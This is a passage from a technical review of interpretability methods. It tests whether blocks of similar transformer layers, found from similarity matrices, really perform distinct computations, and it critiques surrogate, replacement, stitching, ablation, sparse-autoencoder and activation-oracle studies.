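| None | 60.3 | 50.92 |

On Yelp, the first four layers alone score only 0.01 percentage points below all twelve. This test removed layers 9 to 12, the block that was supposed to matter, so it can't show that the block does something special. If anything, it shows that the task doesn't need those layers, since four early layers can learn to do the same work. The similarity matrix may still correctly describe where the twelve-layer model does that work.

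The SST2 results give little support to one possible defense of the test, that the number of distinct layers predicts how many layers a task needs, regardless of where those layers are. Two layers did better than four or eight, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs. The percentages match SST2's public validation set of 872 sentences, so the gap of 1.61 points is 14 sentences. The 8.6-point drop from two layers to one is too large to explain as variation between runs, but a one-layer transformer might do much worse than a two-layer one whatever the matrix looked like.

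Both tests let the network learn after the change. Fine-tuning can move a function into whichever layers remain trainable, so good accuracy afterwards doesn't show where the original network performed that function. To test the block itself, one would remove it from the fully fine-tuned model without further training, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing other sets of four consecutive layers.

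### One layer reused throughout a block

Jacobs and colleagues set a more demanding test for vision transformers. Their block-recurrent hypothesis is that a trained network with many layers can be rewritten as a few layers, each applied several times in a row. For DINOv2-B, which they divide after layer 7, the two-block version would apply one layer B₁ seven times and then another layer B₂ five times. In general, they require that for every layer ℓ,

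E ‖ f_ℓ(x) − B_k^(n_k) ∘ … ∘ B₁^(n₁)(x) ‖ ≤ ε

where f_ℓ(x) is the original network's representation after layer ℓ, nⱼ is the number of times that Bⱼ has run by that point, and E is the average over images. The condition covers the intermediate layers so that a surrogate can't pass by reaching the right output in some other way. Since ε can be any size, the hypothesis is a matter of degree.

To test it, they trained surrogates that they call Raptor. Training has two stages:

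1. Each reused layer learns its own block separately. At first, part of the training consists of predicting the next representation from the original network's correct one. Over the first five epochs (passes through the training images), this part fades out, until the layer works only from its own previous output.
2. The researchers connect the reused layers and train them together to reproduce all 12 representations in sequence, starting from the embedded image.

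The surrogate has to learn from its own outputs because its errors accumulate. A three-block Raptor trained only to predict one step ahead reached 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding training on its own outputs raised this to 72.7%, and the second stage and other refinements brought it to 83.0%.

The next table compares the finished surrogates with DINOv2-B and the smaller DINOv2-S. Jacobs and colleagues froze each network and trained a simple output layer for each task. Segmentation assigns a category to every pixel, and its score measures overlap with the correct regions. The depth task is to estimate how far away each pixel is.

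| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2-S | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2-B | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |

With only two distinct layers, Raptor keeps 96% of DINOv2-B's classification accuracy. But on the two tasks that depend on individual pixels, even with four blocks it does worse than DINOv2-S. It seems to preserve what the whole image shows better than the details of each patch. Its intermediate representations also match the original's only roughly. Their cosine similarity is mostly above 0.7, but 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

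The repeats are not quite identical either. Each reused layer receives the number of the layer it is imitating, and a small network turns this number into factors that rescale the layer's updates and output. This network has only about 40,000 parameters, compared with 7 million in the layer itself, so it can't store several different layers. But it lets the layer behave somewhat differently at each step, and adding this mechanism raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% early in development. Jacobs and colleagues don't report the finished model's accuracy without it.

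Raptor therefore shows that a nearly repeated layer can replace a block and pass through roughly similar states, but not that the original layers repeat a computation. The surrogate was trained on ImageNet for two rounds of 20 epochs, so it could have learned a different solution. A transformer layer trained that thoroughly may be able to imitate many runs of consecutive layers, including runs that cross a block boundary.

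The max-cut partition does better than random partitions, which suggests that the grouping affects how well reuse works. This partly addresses the concern, but it doesn't show that moving a boundary by a single layer would make the surrogate worse.

Raptor also did better on networks trained with more stochastic depth, whose layers are more alike. It reproduced their activations more closely, and both the original networks and the surrogates classified CIFAR-100 more accurately. But stochastic depth trains a network to tolerate missing layers, which could make its layers both more similar and easier to imitate without the similarity causing the ease of imitation. A more informative test would compare blocks within a single network to see whether Raptor best reproduces those with the most similar layers.

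Raptor reproduced the activations of untrained transformers better than those of trained ones, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that blocks are functional units. Residual connections don't fully explain this, because Raptor did only slightly worse after Jacobs and colleagues removed them from an untrained network. An untrained network has no learned stages, so a surrogate's success in matching activations isn't by itself evidence of them. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the block structure comes partly from the architecture and partly from training. The accuracy results are better evidence about the part that comes from training, since an untrained network has no useful accuracy to preserve.

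### Exchanging layers

Surrogates are new modules, so they can't show directly what the original layers do. Jacobs and colleagues therefore also replaced one, two or three layers of DINOv2-B with copies of its other layers and measured ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy was preserved when the copies came from the same block but collapsed when they came from a different block. They conclude that layers within a block are functionally interchangeable.

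This is the most direct evidence that the blocks reflect function, but distance could explain much of it. Layers in the same block are usually close together. In DINOv2-B, with a boundary after layer 7, two layers are on average 2.5 layers apart if they are in the same block and 6 apart if they are in different blocks. Even in a network whose layers changed steadily with depth, copying a nearby layer would do less damage than copying a distant one. A fair test compares pairs of layers that are the same distance apart. If layers 6 and 7 can replace each other but layers 7 and 8 can't, the boundary matters.

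A second check is to remove the layer instead of replacing it. If the network performs equally well without the layer, the fact that a copy of its neighbour can replace it is not evidence that the two layers perform the same operation. Both may make small updates that the network doesn't need. The layers are more meaningfully interchangeable if removing one damages the network's performance and putting a copy of its neighbour in its place repairs the damage.

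### One layer applied once

Tomar and colleagues accept that the blocks exist but deny that they come from a repeated operation. As they see it, a block approximates one ideal step, and each of its layers moves a little towards the same result, so a single layer should be able to make the whole step. Their method, Transformer-Within-Transformer (TWT), replaces each block with one ordinary transformer layer that runs only once.

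They first try every layer in the block, and an average of the layers' weights, as a starting point for the surrogate, and choose whichever comes closest to turning the block's input into its output. They then train all the surrogates together to match the original network's representations at the end of each block and at the end of the network. Unlike Raptor, the surrogates don't have to reproduce the representations between those points.

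Tomar and colleagues compared TWT with their own Raptor models and with WDPruning, which keeps only the first few layers. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent for three 12-layer networks.

| Network | Original | Raptor, 6 blocks | TWT, 6 layers | First 6 layers | Raptor, 5 blocks | TWT, 5 layers | First 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 83.1 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
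| DINOv2 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
| DINOv3 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 83.3 |

With six blocks, one pass through each surrogate does about as well as Raptor's repeated passes and takes half the computation. This supports Tomar and colleagues' main objection. If a layer that runs once can replace a block, being able to replace it with a repeated layer is no evidence that the original network repeats an operation.

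The comparison is less favourable to TWT when the blocks are longer. With six surrogates for 12 layers, each replaces only two layers on average. With five blocks, Raptor is one percentage point better on DINOv2. With six, it is still better at segmentation, scoring 44.2 against TWT's 42.9 on DINOv2 and 49.1 against 47.4 on DINOv3. Some of the intermediate steps therefore seem useful, at least for details of the image. But Raptor uses about twice as much computation, so its advantage could come from the extra passes through attention, whether or not they share weights.

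WDPruning is the more informative comparison because it ignores the blocks. When it keeps the first five layers and trains them to imitate the full network, its accuracy is within 0.1 points of TWT's on all three models. With six layers, TWT is better by 0.1 to 0.7 points, though WDPruning's models have about 6 million more parameters, which may help them. Following the blocks therefore makes little difference when classifying ordinary photographs, so TWT's accuracy is weak evidence that each block is one step of computation.

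The blocks may matter more for images of tissue. Tomar and colleagues tested two pathology models on slides from the training dataset and from elsewhere. For H0-mini with four layers and one of their two slide classifiers, TWT and WDPruning both scored about 93.7 for agreement with the correct grade on prostate slides from the training dataset. On prostate slides from elsewhere, TWT scored 69.7, WDPruning 55.5, and the full model 69.1. Following the blocks may have preserved something general that the first four layers lack, but TWT also differs from WDPruning in how it initializes and trains its layers.

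TWT sometimes improved on the full pathology models. Tomar and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers accumulate noise from unfamiliar images and that collapsing the block removes it. As evidence, they show that the shortened H0-mini's representations vary 38% to 50% less under changes to the images' colours and geometry. However, they had trained the surrogates on images with altered colours, which would teach them to ignore such changes even without shortening the network. Raptor, which runs as many steps as the original, also improved on the full model in several of the same tests.

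### Linear maps and stitching

A transformer layer is a powerful replacement, so it can hide how complicated the original block was. Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024), in *TOAST*, replace runs of layers in vision transformers with the simplest modules possible. One is the identity, which skips the layers. The other is a linear map T that minimises

‖X_e − T(X_s)‖²

where X_s is the representation entering the run and X_e the one leaving it. A formula gives the best T from 500 images, without any gradual training. The same T acts on each token separately, so it can't move information between patches as attention does. If it can replace a run of layers, their attention was not essential to the task.

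The table shows ImageNet accuracy after Cannistraci and colleagues trained a new classifier on each altered network. Their classifier is simpler than the one Jacobs and colleagues used, so DINOv2-B has a lower baseline accuracy.

| Network | Layers replaced | Original (%) | Skipped (%) | Linear map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 2 | 74.52 | 65.47 | 73.43 |
| DINOv2-B | 7 | 74.52 | 28.84 | 73.01 |
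| DINOv2-B | 2, 4 and 6, each separately | 74.52 | 6.98 | 61.02 |
| DINOv2-B | 2–5 together | 74.52 | 3.58 | 27.70 |
| DeiT-S | 12 | 73.85 | 73.67 | 73.78 |
| ViT-L | 19–24 together | 78.55 | 66.81 | 66.87 |

Layer 7 of DINOv2-B shows that a layer can be important without being complex. Skipping it severely harms classification, but a linear map can replace it with almost no loss. The later layers evidently depend on a change of coordinates that layer 7 makes, while its nonlinear computation matters much less for this task.

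Replacing layers 2 to 5 with one linear map fails badly, even though the max-cut puts all four in the same block. Replacing layers 2, 4 and 6 with three separate linear maps works much better, probably because layers 3 and 5 can still move information between patches. High similarity between layers in a block therefore doesn't mean that the block does something simple. Since a transformer layer can replace the whole block fairly well, the single linear map likely fails because it lacks attention, a nonlinear operation, or both.

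Whether a run of layers matters also depends on the task. Skipping the last six layers of ViT-L lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points on ImageNet but only one on CIFAR-100. A block can therefore be important for the finer distinctions in ImageNet even if it is dispensable for telling apart 100 classes of small pictures, so researchers should specify the task when they claim that a block can be replaced.

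Here too, retraining can obscure the result. When a linear map replaced layers 2 to 5 of DINOv2-B, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 62% with only the classifier trained and 90% after fine-tuning the entire network. The original network reached 93% after the same fine-tuning. The 62% figure is a better guide to what the four layers had been doing, because the 90% figure includes whatever the other layers learned to do in their place.

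Cannistraci and colleagues choose which layers to replace by fitting linear maps between the class tokens of pairs of layers, using only 50 images, and ranking the pairs by the remaining error. A class token in DINOv2-B has 768 numbers, so an ordinary linear fit could match all 50 tokens exactly for any pair of layers. The ranking is informative only if they restrict the fit or measure the error on other images.

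These replacements are closely related to model stitching, where a small trained map connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. If the combined network works, the later layers can use the representation they receive, so stitching tests function more directly than CKA does. A researcher can also stitch a network to itself, for example by connecting layer 3 to layer 8 and skipping the layers between them.

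Success at stitching can be misleading, especially when the map learns from the final labels. Suppose the early layers already separate positive reviews from negative ones. The map could then send every positive review to one vector that the later layers classify as positive, and every negative review to another that they classify as negative. The combined network would be accurate even if the map discarded everything else in the reviews. Training the map to reproduce the later layer's activations, as Cannistraci and colleagues do, makes this shortcut less likely. Even then, success shows only that the representations are compatible, and quite different computations can produce compatible representations.

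### Evidence for a distinct job

None of the replacements shows that a block does something the other blocks don't. To show that, the researcher needs to damage the block and find that some abilities get worse while others stay intact.

Hinostroza and colleagues provide a useful measure of damage. If A is the model's accuracy, A₋ the accuracy after removing some part of it, and r the accuracy of guessing, the part's relevance is

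1 − max(A₋ − r, 0) / max(A − r, 0)

A part's relevance is 1 if removing it reduces the model to guessing, and 0 if removing it makes no difference. For example, if guessing gives 25% accuracy and removing a block reduces the model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, the block's relevance is 0.75. Relevance is negative if removing the part improves the model, and meaningless if the full model does no better than guessing.

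In experiments that removed single layers, a layer's relevance varied greatly between tasks, which cosine similarity doesn't show. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on mathematical instructions and about 1% on coding instructions. Removing layer 23 of Mistral reduced accuracy on coding by about 6% but improved it on mathematics by about 25%. The result for OLMo could mean that layer 14 does something specific to mathematics, or that the mathematical task is more fragile and would suffer from the loss of almost any layer.

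If removing one block of a network harms performance on mathematics but not coding, and removing another block of the same network does the reverse, the results can't be explained by one task simply being more fragile. Hinostroza and colleagues report such measurements mainly for single layers, although their score works equally well for several layers at once. Removing a block may also disrupt later layers merely because they receive unfamiliar activations. Replacing the block's output with its average over many inputs would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

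To check whether the boundary in the similarity matrix marks a change in function, the researcher would repeat the test on runs of layers that have the same length but cross the boundary. In a 12-layer network with a boundary after layer 7, one could remove layers 5 to 7 and, separately, layers 8 to 10, then compare the effects with those of removing layers 6 to 8 and layers 7 to 9. If the boundary separates two functions, the first two removals should affect different abilities, and each of the other two should affect both sets. If the effects change gradually as the removed run starts later in the network, function changes with depth, but not especially at the boundary.

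## Working out what each block computes

A block can pass every intervention test without our knowing what it computes. Gao and colleagues write that knowing the partition "could facilitate further decoding" of a network's functions, but they don't demonstrate this. They don't work out what layers 1 to 8 of BERT compute, for instance, and they point out that GW distance only shows which layers are worth examining, not what operations those layers perform. Other researchers have built tools for most of the steps in decoding, though usually for other purposes.

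### Finding the inputs that move

A similarity score measures how much two layers differ but doesn't show which inputs they treat differently, a limitation that *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) points out in CKA. The distance tables behind the score do show this. The researcher compares the table for the last layer before a boundary with the table for the first layer after it, and looks for the pairs of inputs whose distance has changed most. If two inputs move closer together, the network has removed or reduced a difference between them, and if they move apart, it has begun to distinguish them. Comparing the tables for a block's input and output shows the combined effect of all its layers.

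Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, provide a method for this, called RDX. It first replaces distances with ranks, so that an input's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, the next at distance 2, and so on, which removes the effect of scale. For inputs i and j with ranks A(i, j) at one site and B(i, j) at another, it then computes

G(i, j) = tanh(γ × (A(i, j) − B(i, j)) / min(A(i, j), B(i, j)))

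where γ controls how quickly the score levels off. Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to changes among close neighbours. A pair with ranks of 1 and 101 has changed by as many places as a pair with ranks of 500 and 600, but before the tanh its score is 500 times larger. Spectral clustering then finds groups of inputs that are close together at site A and far apart at site B, and the researcher looks at 9 to 25 images from each group. If A is the layer after the boundary and B the layer before it, these are the inputs that have come together. Exchanging A and B finds the ones that have separated.

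Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on differences they had created themselves. They trained one digit classifier to give upside-down digits their usual labels and another to give them new labels. RDX correctly showed that only the first classifier mixed upright and upside-down digits, while two standard methods produced groups with no clear theme. RDX also scored higher on the share of pairs in a group that are closer in one representation than in the other, but RDX selects groups by a similar criterion, and the researchers warn against relying on that score alone. All their experiments compare separate image models or versions of a model. The same calculation can also compare two layers of one network, since it needs only two distance tables for the same inputs, but the resulting groups may not be as easy to interpret.

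At the late boundary in BERT fine-tuned on Yelp, RDX might return just two groups, the positive reviews and the negative reviews, so it would be worth running it on each class separately.

### An illustration with modular sums

Model L, the small transformer that Gao and colleagues trained layer by layer, shows how a change in distances could suggest a function. What follows is an illustration worked out from the definition of its task, not a reported result. The three stages compute c₁ = (a + b) mod 59, c₂ = (c₁ + b) mod 31 and c = (c₂ + b) mod 17. Consider two inputs:

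| Input (a, b) | c₁ | c₂ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (57, 5) | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| (29, 5) | 34 | 8 | 13 |

The second stage only needs to pass on c₂ and b, which are the same for both inputs. If it discards c₁, the inputs end up at the same point. If the first stage had placed c₁ on a circle of 59 equally spaced points, the values 3 and 34 would be almost opposite each other, so discarding c₁ would remove nearly the largest possible difference in c₁ between two inputs.

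Over all 3,481 inputs, 1,652 pairs would merge in this way. In every pair, b is the same and the values of c₁ differ by 31, which suggests a remainder modulo 31. A researcher who hadn't yet identified c₁ would see that the merging inputs share b and that their values of a differ by either 28 or 31. These two differences add up to 59, which suggests that an earlier step wraps around at 59.

The first stage would produce no mergers, because c₁ and b together still determine a:

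a = (c₁ − b) mod 59

Every input therefore keeps its own point, but the distances between points change. If a, b and c₁ all lie on circles of the same size, replacing a with c₁ brings two inputs with the same c₁ but different values of b 29% closer together. A researcher who looked only for mergers would miss this change, which is a much fainter signal than two opposite points becoming one and harder to recognise without a hypothesis.

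Mergers are also easy to miss in a sample. The 1,652 pairs are among about six million, and a random sample of 1,000 inputs, the size Gao and colleagues used for GW, would contain only about 136 of them. RDX might miss even these, because it looks for groups large enough to fill a grid of images and each merged group has two members. Listing the individual pairs that moved most would work better here.

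A complete merger is unusually strong evidence, because later layers can't distinguish two inputs that have identical representations at every token. A near-merger is weaker evidence, because a later layer may amplify the small remaining difference. Model L might well show only near-mergers. Its training required the output of layer 2 to contain c₂ and b, but didn't require the layer to remove c₁. A residual connection carries c₁ forward unless the layer's update cancels it.

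### Testing the proposed function

Mergers show which distinctions a stage discards but don't fully determine what it computes. The same pairs would merge if the second stage computed c₁ mod 31 and kept b without adding it. To tell whether the stage adds b, the researcher needs to run three kinds of test on inputs with different values of b.

The simplest test is to train linear probes before and after the second stage. If the stage computes c₂, the probes should predict c₂ much better after it than before. After the stage, they should also predict c₂ better than they predict c₁ mod 31 or (c₁ + 2b) mod 31, which are also functions of c₁ and b.

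For an ordinary network, the equivalent is a set of inputs that differ in only one property. Saha and colleagues built such sets for image models by pairing each picture with one of the same scene in a different artistic style and one of a different scene in the same style. If a block removes style, the network's representations of two pictures that differ only in style should become more similar as they pass through it, while those of pictures that differ in content should stay distinct.

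Next, the researcher fits a simple map from the block's input to its output. For Model L this can be the formula itself, which has no adjustable numbers and must be right for every input. When there is no formula to try, a sparse network is one option. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes one that maps the activations x at one layer to those at a later layer, y:

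h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂h + b₂

A penalty keeps most of the entries in h at zero. Each remaining entry works as a rule that detects one direction in the input and adds another direction to the output. The researcher can study these rules one by one, but there are a great many of them (24,576 for BERT). Like the linear maps of Cannistraci and colleagues, the map also misses whatever the block does through attention. In a residual network, the map should predict y − x rather than y, because a map that merely copied its input could look accurate if the target were y.

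The most demanding test changes the proposed variable inside the network. Saha and colleagues transform a layer's activations with their matrix Q, set the coordinates for one function to zero, and transform back with Q⁻¹. This shows whether the variable matters. Replacing the coordinates with those from another input shows how later layers use the variable, because the hypothesis then predicts a specific new answer.

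Suppose the researcher has found a subspace at the end of Model L's second stage that holds either c₂ or c₁ mod 31, separately from b. The researcher runs the network on (57, 5) and replaces the subspace's contents with those from the input (10, 40), which has c₁ = 50, c₂ = 28 and c = 0.

| What the researcher replaces | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 |
| c₂ | 16 |
| c₁ mod 31 | 12 |
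| The whole representation | 0 |

An answer of 16 would support c₂, since (28 + 5) mod 17 = 16, and an answer of 12 would support c₁ mod 31. An answer of 13 would mean that later layers ignore the subspace, and an answer of 0 would mean that the subspace also contains b. A swap could give the right answer by luck about one time in 17, so the researcher would repeat it with many pairs of inputs. The donor should have a different b, because with the same b both hypotheses predict the same answer.

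### Describing how a block changes its input

Jacobs and colleagues come closest to decoding blocks that they found from layer similarity. They treat a vision transformer's layers as steps in time and study how each token's vector moves. Since the vectors grow longer throughout the network, they consider only direction. The angular speed of a token at layer ℓ is

s = arccos(x̂₍ℓ₊₁₎ · x̂₍ℓ₎)

where x̂ is the token's vector scaled to length 1.

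In DINOv2-B, the class token turned sharply late in the network, the register tokens (extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image) moved slowly and steadily, and the patch tokens moved at speeds in between. Speeds changed abruptly at the block boundaries. This is weaker support for the boundaries than it appears, because angular speed is computed from the cosine similarity of neighbouring layers, and the boundaries also came from cosine similarities. The differences between token types are more informative. They fit the class token's role of collecting information about the whole image, and they suggest that a late block processes different types of token differently.

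Jacobs and colleagues also found that the updates became simpler with depth. Each update is a vector of 768 numbers, but the effective number of dimensions fell to about six in the last block. When the researchers followed 1,000 images from five classes through the network, the vectors for images of the same class ended up in the same compact region. After a small disturbance, the vectors on average bent back towards their original path.

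These measurements narrow the search for a block's function. If the last block's updates use about six directions, the researcher can inspect those directions and the images at their extremes instead of all 768 dimensions. But the updates could use few directions either because the block sorts images into classes or because it adds nearly the same vector to every patch. Jacobs and colleagues also approximated the layer-to-layer movement with a rank-10 linear map for each type of token. A useful next step would be to fit a separate map within each block and test it on the other block's layers, to see whether the movement follows a different rule after the boundary.

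### One dictionary for each group of layers

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary, ideally with meanings people can recognise, such as "text about law". Its encoder turns an activation vector into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions. Researchers usually train one autoencoder for every layer. Training one for each group of layers instead would reduce the amount of training, and Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) tested this on three Pythia language models in *Group-SAE*.

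They measured the distance between each pair of layers as the average angle between their activations, then repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest distance between their most distant layers. They trained one autoencoder per group on activations from randomly chosen layers within it. They chose the smallest number of groups for which the largest distance within a group, averaged over groups, was below 0.2. Reconstruction worsened faster above 0.2. They left out the last layer, which consistently behaved differently.

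Ghilardi and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the same number of evenly sized groups, so this is the most direct published test here of whether grouping layers by similarity works better than spacing the groups evenly. In the table, unexplained variance is the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The last two columns give the increase in the model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces a layer's real activations.

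| Model | Groups | Unexplained variance, by similarity | Unexplained variance, even | Added error (%), by similarity | Added error (%), even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 0.108 | 0.114 | 6.01 | 5.40 |
| Pythia-410M | 9 | 0.138 | 0.145 | 5.94 | 6.01 |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 0.182 | 0.189 | 6.43 | 6.63 |

Grouping layers by similarity reduced the unexplained variance by 4% to 5%. The benefit to the models' predictions was smaller and less consistent. The added error rose by 11% in the smallest model and fell by 1% and 3% in the others. The groups contained only two or three layers on average, so the two ways of grouping them can't have differed much. Most of the benefit came from sharing dictionaries between layers, however they were grouped, which reduced computation by 43% to 54% compared with one full-sized autoencoder per layer.

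The result is also weak evidence for stages, because layers with similar directions should be easier to reconstruct from a shared dictionary whether they form a stage or are just neighbours in a network whose directions change steadily with depth. A better test would use another of their findings, that a feature typically peaks at one layer and spreads to adjacent layers. If a boundary separates two stages, features should spread less across it than across the same number of layers inside a block.

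A crosscoder may be more useful for studying a single boundary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a crosscoder encodes the activations of several layers into one shared set of features and has a separate decoder for each layer. If trained on the layers on either side of a boundary, it could identify features that only one of them uses, which the network may have just computed or discarded. A related design in *fmxcoders* (2026) is also meant to find features that extend across layers.

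Massive activations can distort this analysis as well as the similarity matrix. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. Between about 3% and 93% of the 50 most important features reappeared with another random seed, depending on the version of the method. One version let the direction with the most variance bypass the dictionary. In another test on these layers, about 7% of features belonged only to one layer and 21% only to the other, but more than 2,700 features were active at a time, far too many to inspect. A feature found on only one side of a boundary should therefore reappear across seeds before anyone interprets it.

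### Putting activations into words

A newer approach trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) inserts activation vectors into a copy of the model along with a question, such as whether a text is positive. It trains this copy to answer questions about system prompts, answer yes-or-no classification questions, and predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

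The oracles could recover information that wasn't in the text. Some models were fine-tuned to output hints about a secret word but not the word itself. The oracles identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. They can also take the difference between two activation vectors as input. When Karvonen and colleagues gave them the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, they could identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice.

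A researcher could ask an oracle the same question on both sides of a boundary, or give it the difference between the two layers' activations. Neither use quite matches its training. Karvonen and colleagues trained on layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth, so studying a boundary elsewhere would require more training. The oracle also rescales each vector to a standard length, which would make a tiny change between layers look as large as an important one.

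The oracle's answers also need checking. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that current oracles invent details and give vague answers, and that the paper's changes to training improved capability only marginally. It also warns that an oracle may reconstruct the input text and answer from that. This would be especially misleading at a boundary, because if the text can be recovered from the layers on both sides, the oracle could give the same answer for both even though the network had computed something new in between.

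A change in the oracle's answer can also mislead. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can describe, and reports fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If sarcasm appears in an oracle's answers only after layer 9, the concept may have been present earlier in a form the oracle couldn't describe. Probing for sarcasm before and after layer 9 would help check this. The oracle is most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which the researcher then tests by probing and swapping.

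### What a partition adds, and how to measure it

A reliable partition gives the researcher fewer places to look. A 12-layer network with one boundary has three important sites (the input, the boundary and the output) instead of 13. Each block also has a natural input and output, so the researcher can look for a function that maps the input to the output.

A wrong boundary can make the function harder to find. In the modular sum, suppose the partition joins the first two stages into one block. The researcher then has to explain c₂ in terms of a and b, and would find that

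c₂ = (a + 2b) mod 31 when a + b is less than 59

c₂ = (a + 2b + 3) mod 31 otherwise

The second line applies to 1,711 of the 3,481 inputs. Both lines are correct, but the added 3 seems arbitrary to a reader who doesn't know that an earlier sum wraps around at 59. A boundary inside a stage causes the opposite problem, because the site may contain a half-finished result that matches no simple function. A boundary between layers also doesn't make it easier to separate two functions that run in parallel.

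How much is gained by choosing layers by similarity instead of spacing them evenly depends on how uneven the stages are. In a 12-layer network, the layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the depth are 3, 6 and 9. Layer 9 is just one layer from the boundary in BERT on Yelp, so similarity can't help much there. In a 24-layer network whose stages ended after layers 2, 4 and 24, the evenly spaced layers would be 6, 12 and 18, all in the last stage. A fair comparison should therefore include many networks where the two methods choose clearly different layers.

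Both methods should get the same number of sites, the same decoding tools and the same amount of time. The people proposing functions should not know how the sites were chosen. The comparison should also control for depth, because *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) notes that middle layers are typically harder to reconstruct from sparse features than early layers and the last few. A method that chose more late layers could look better for that reason alone. Moving each similarity-based site by one or two layers in either direction would provide a third set of sites at nearly the same depth.

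On networks built to follow a known program, the score can be the number of intermediate results that people identify correctly. For ordinary networks, each proposed function should predict how the output changes when the researcher swaps its variable between new inputs, and the score is how often the prediction is right. The comparison needs a reasonable number of networks. With 20 networks and two equally good methods, either method would win on at least 15 networks about 4% of the time in total.
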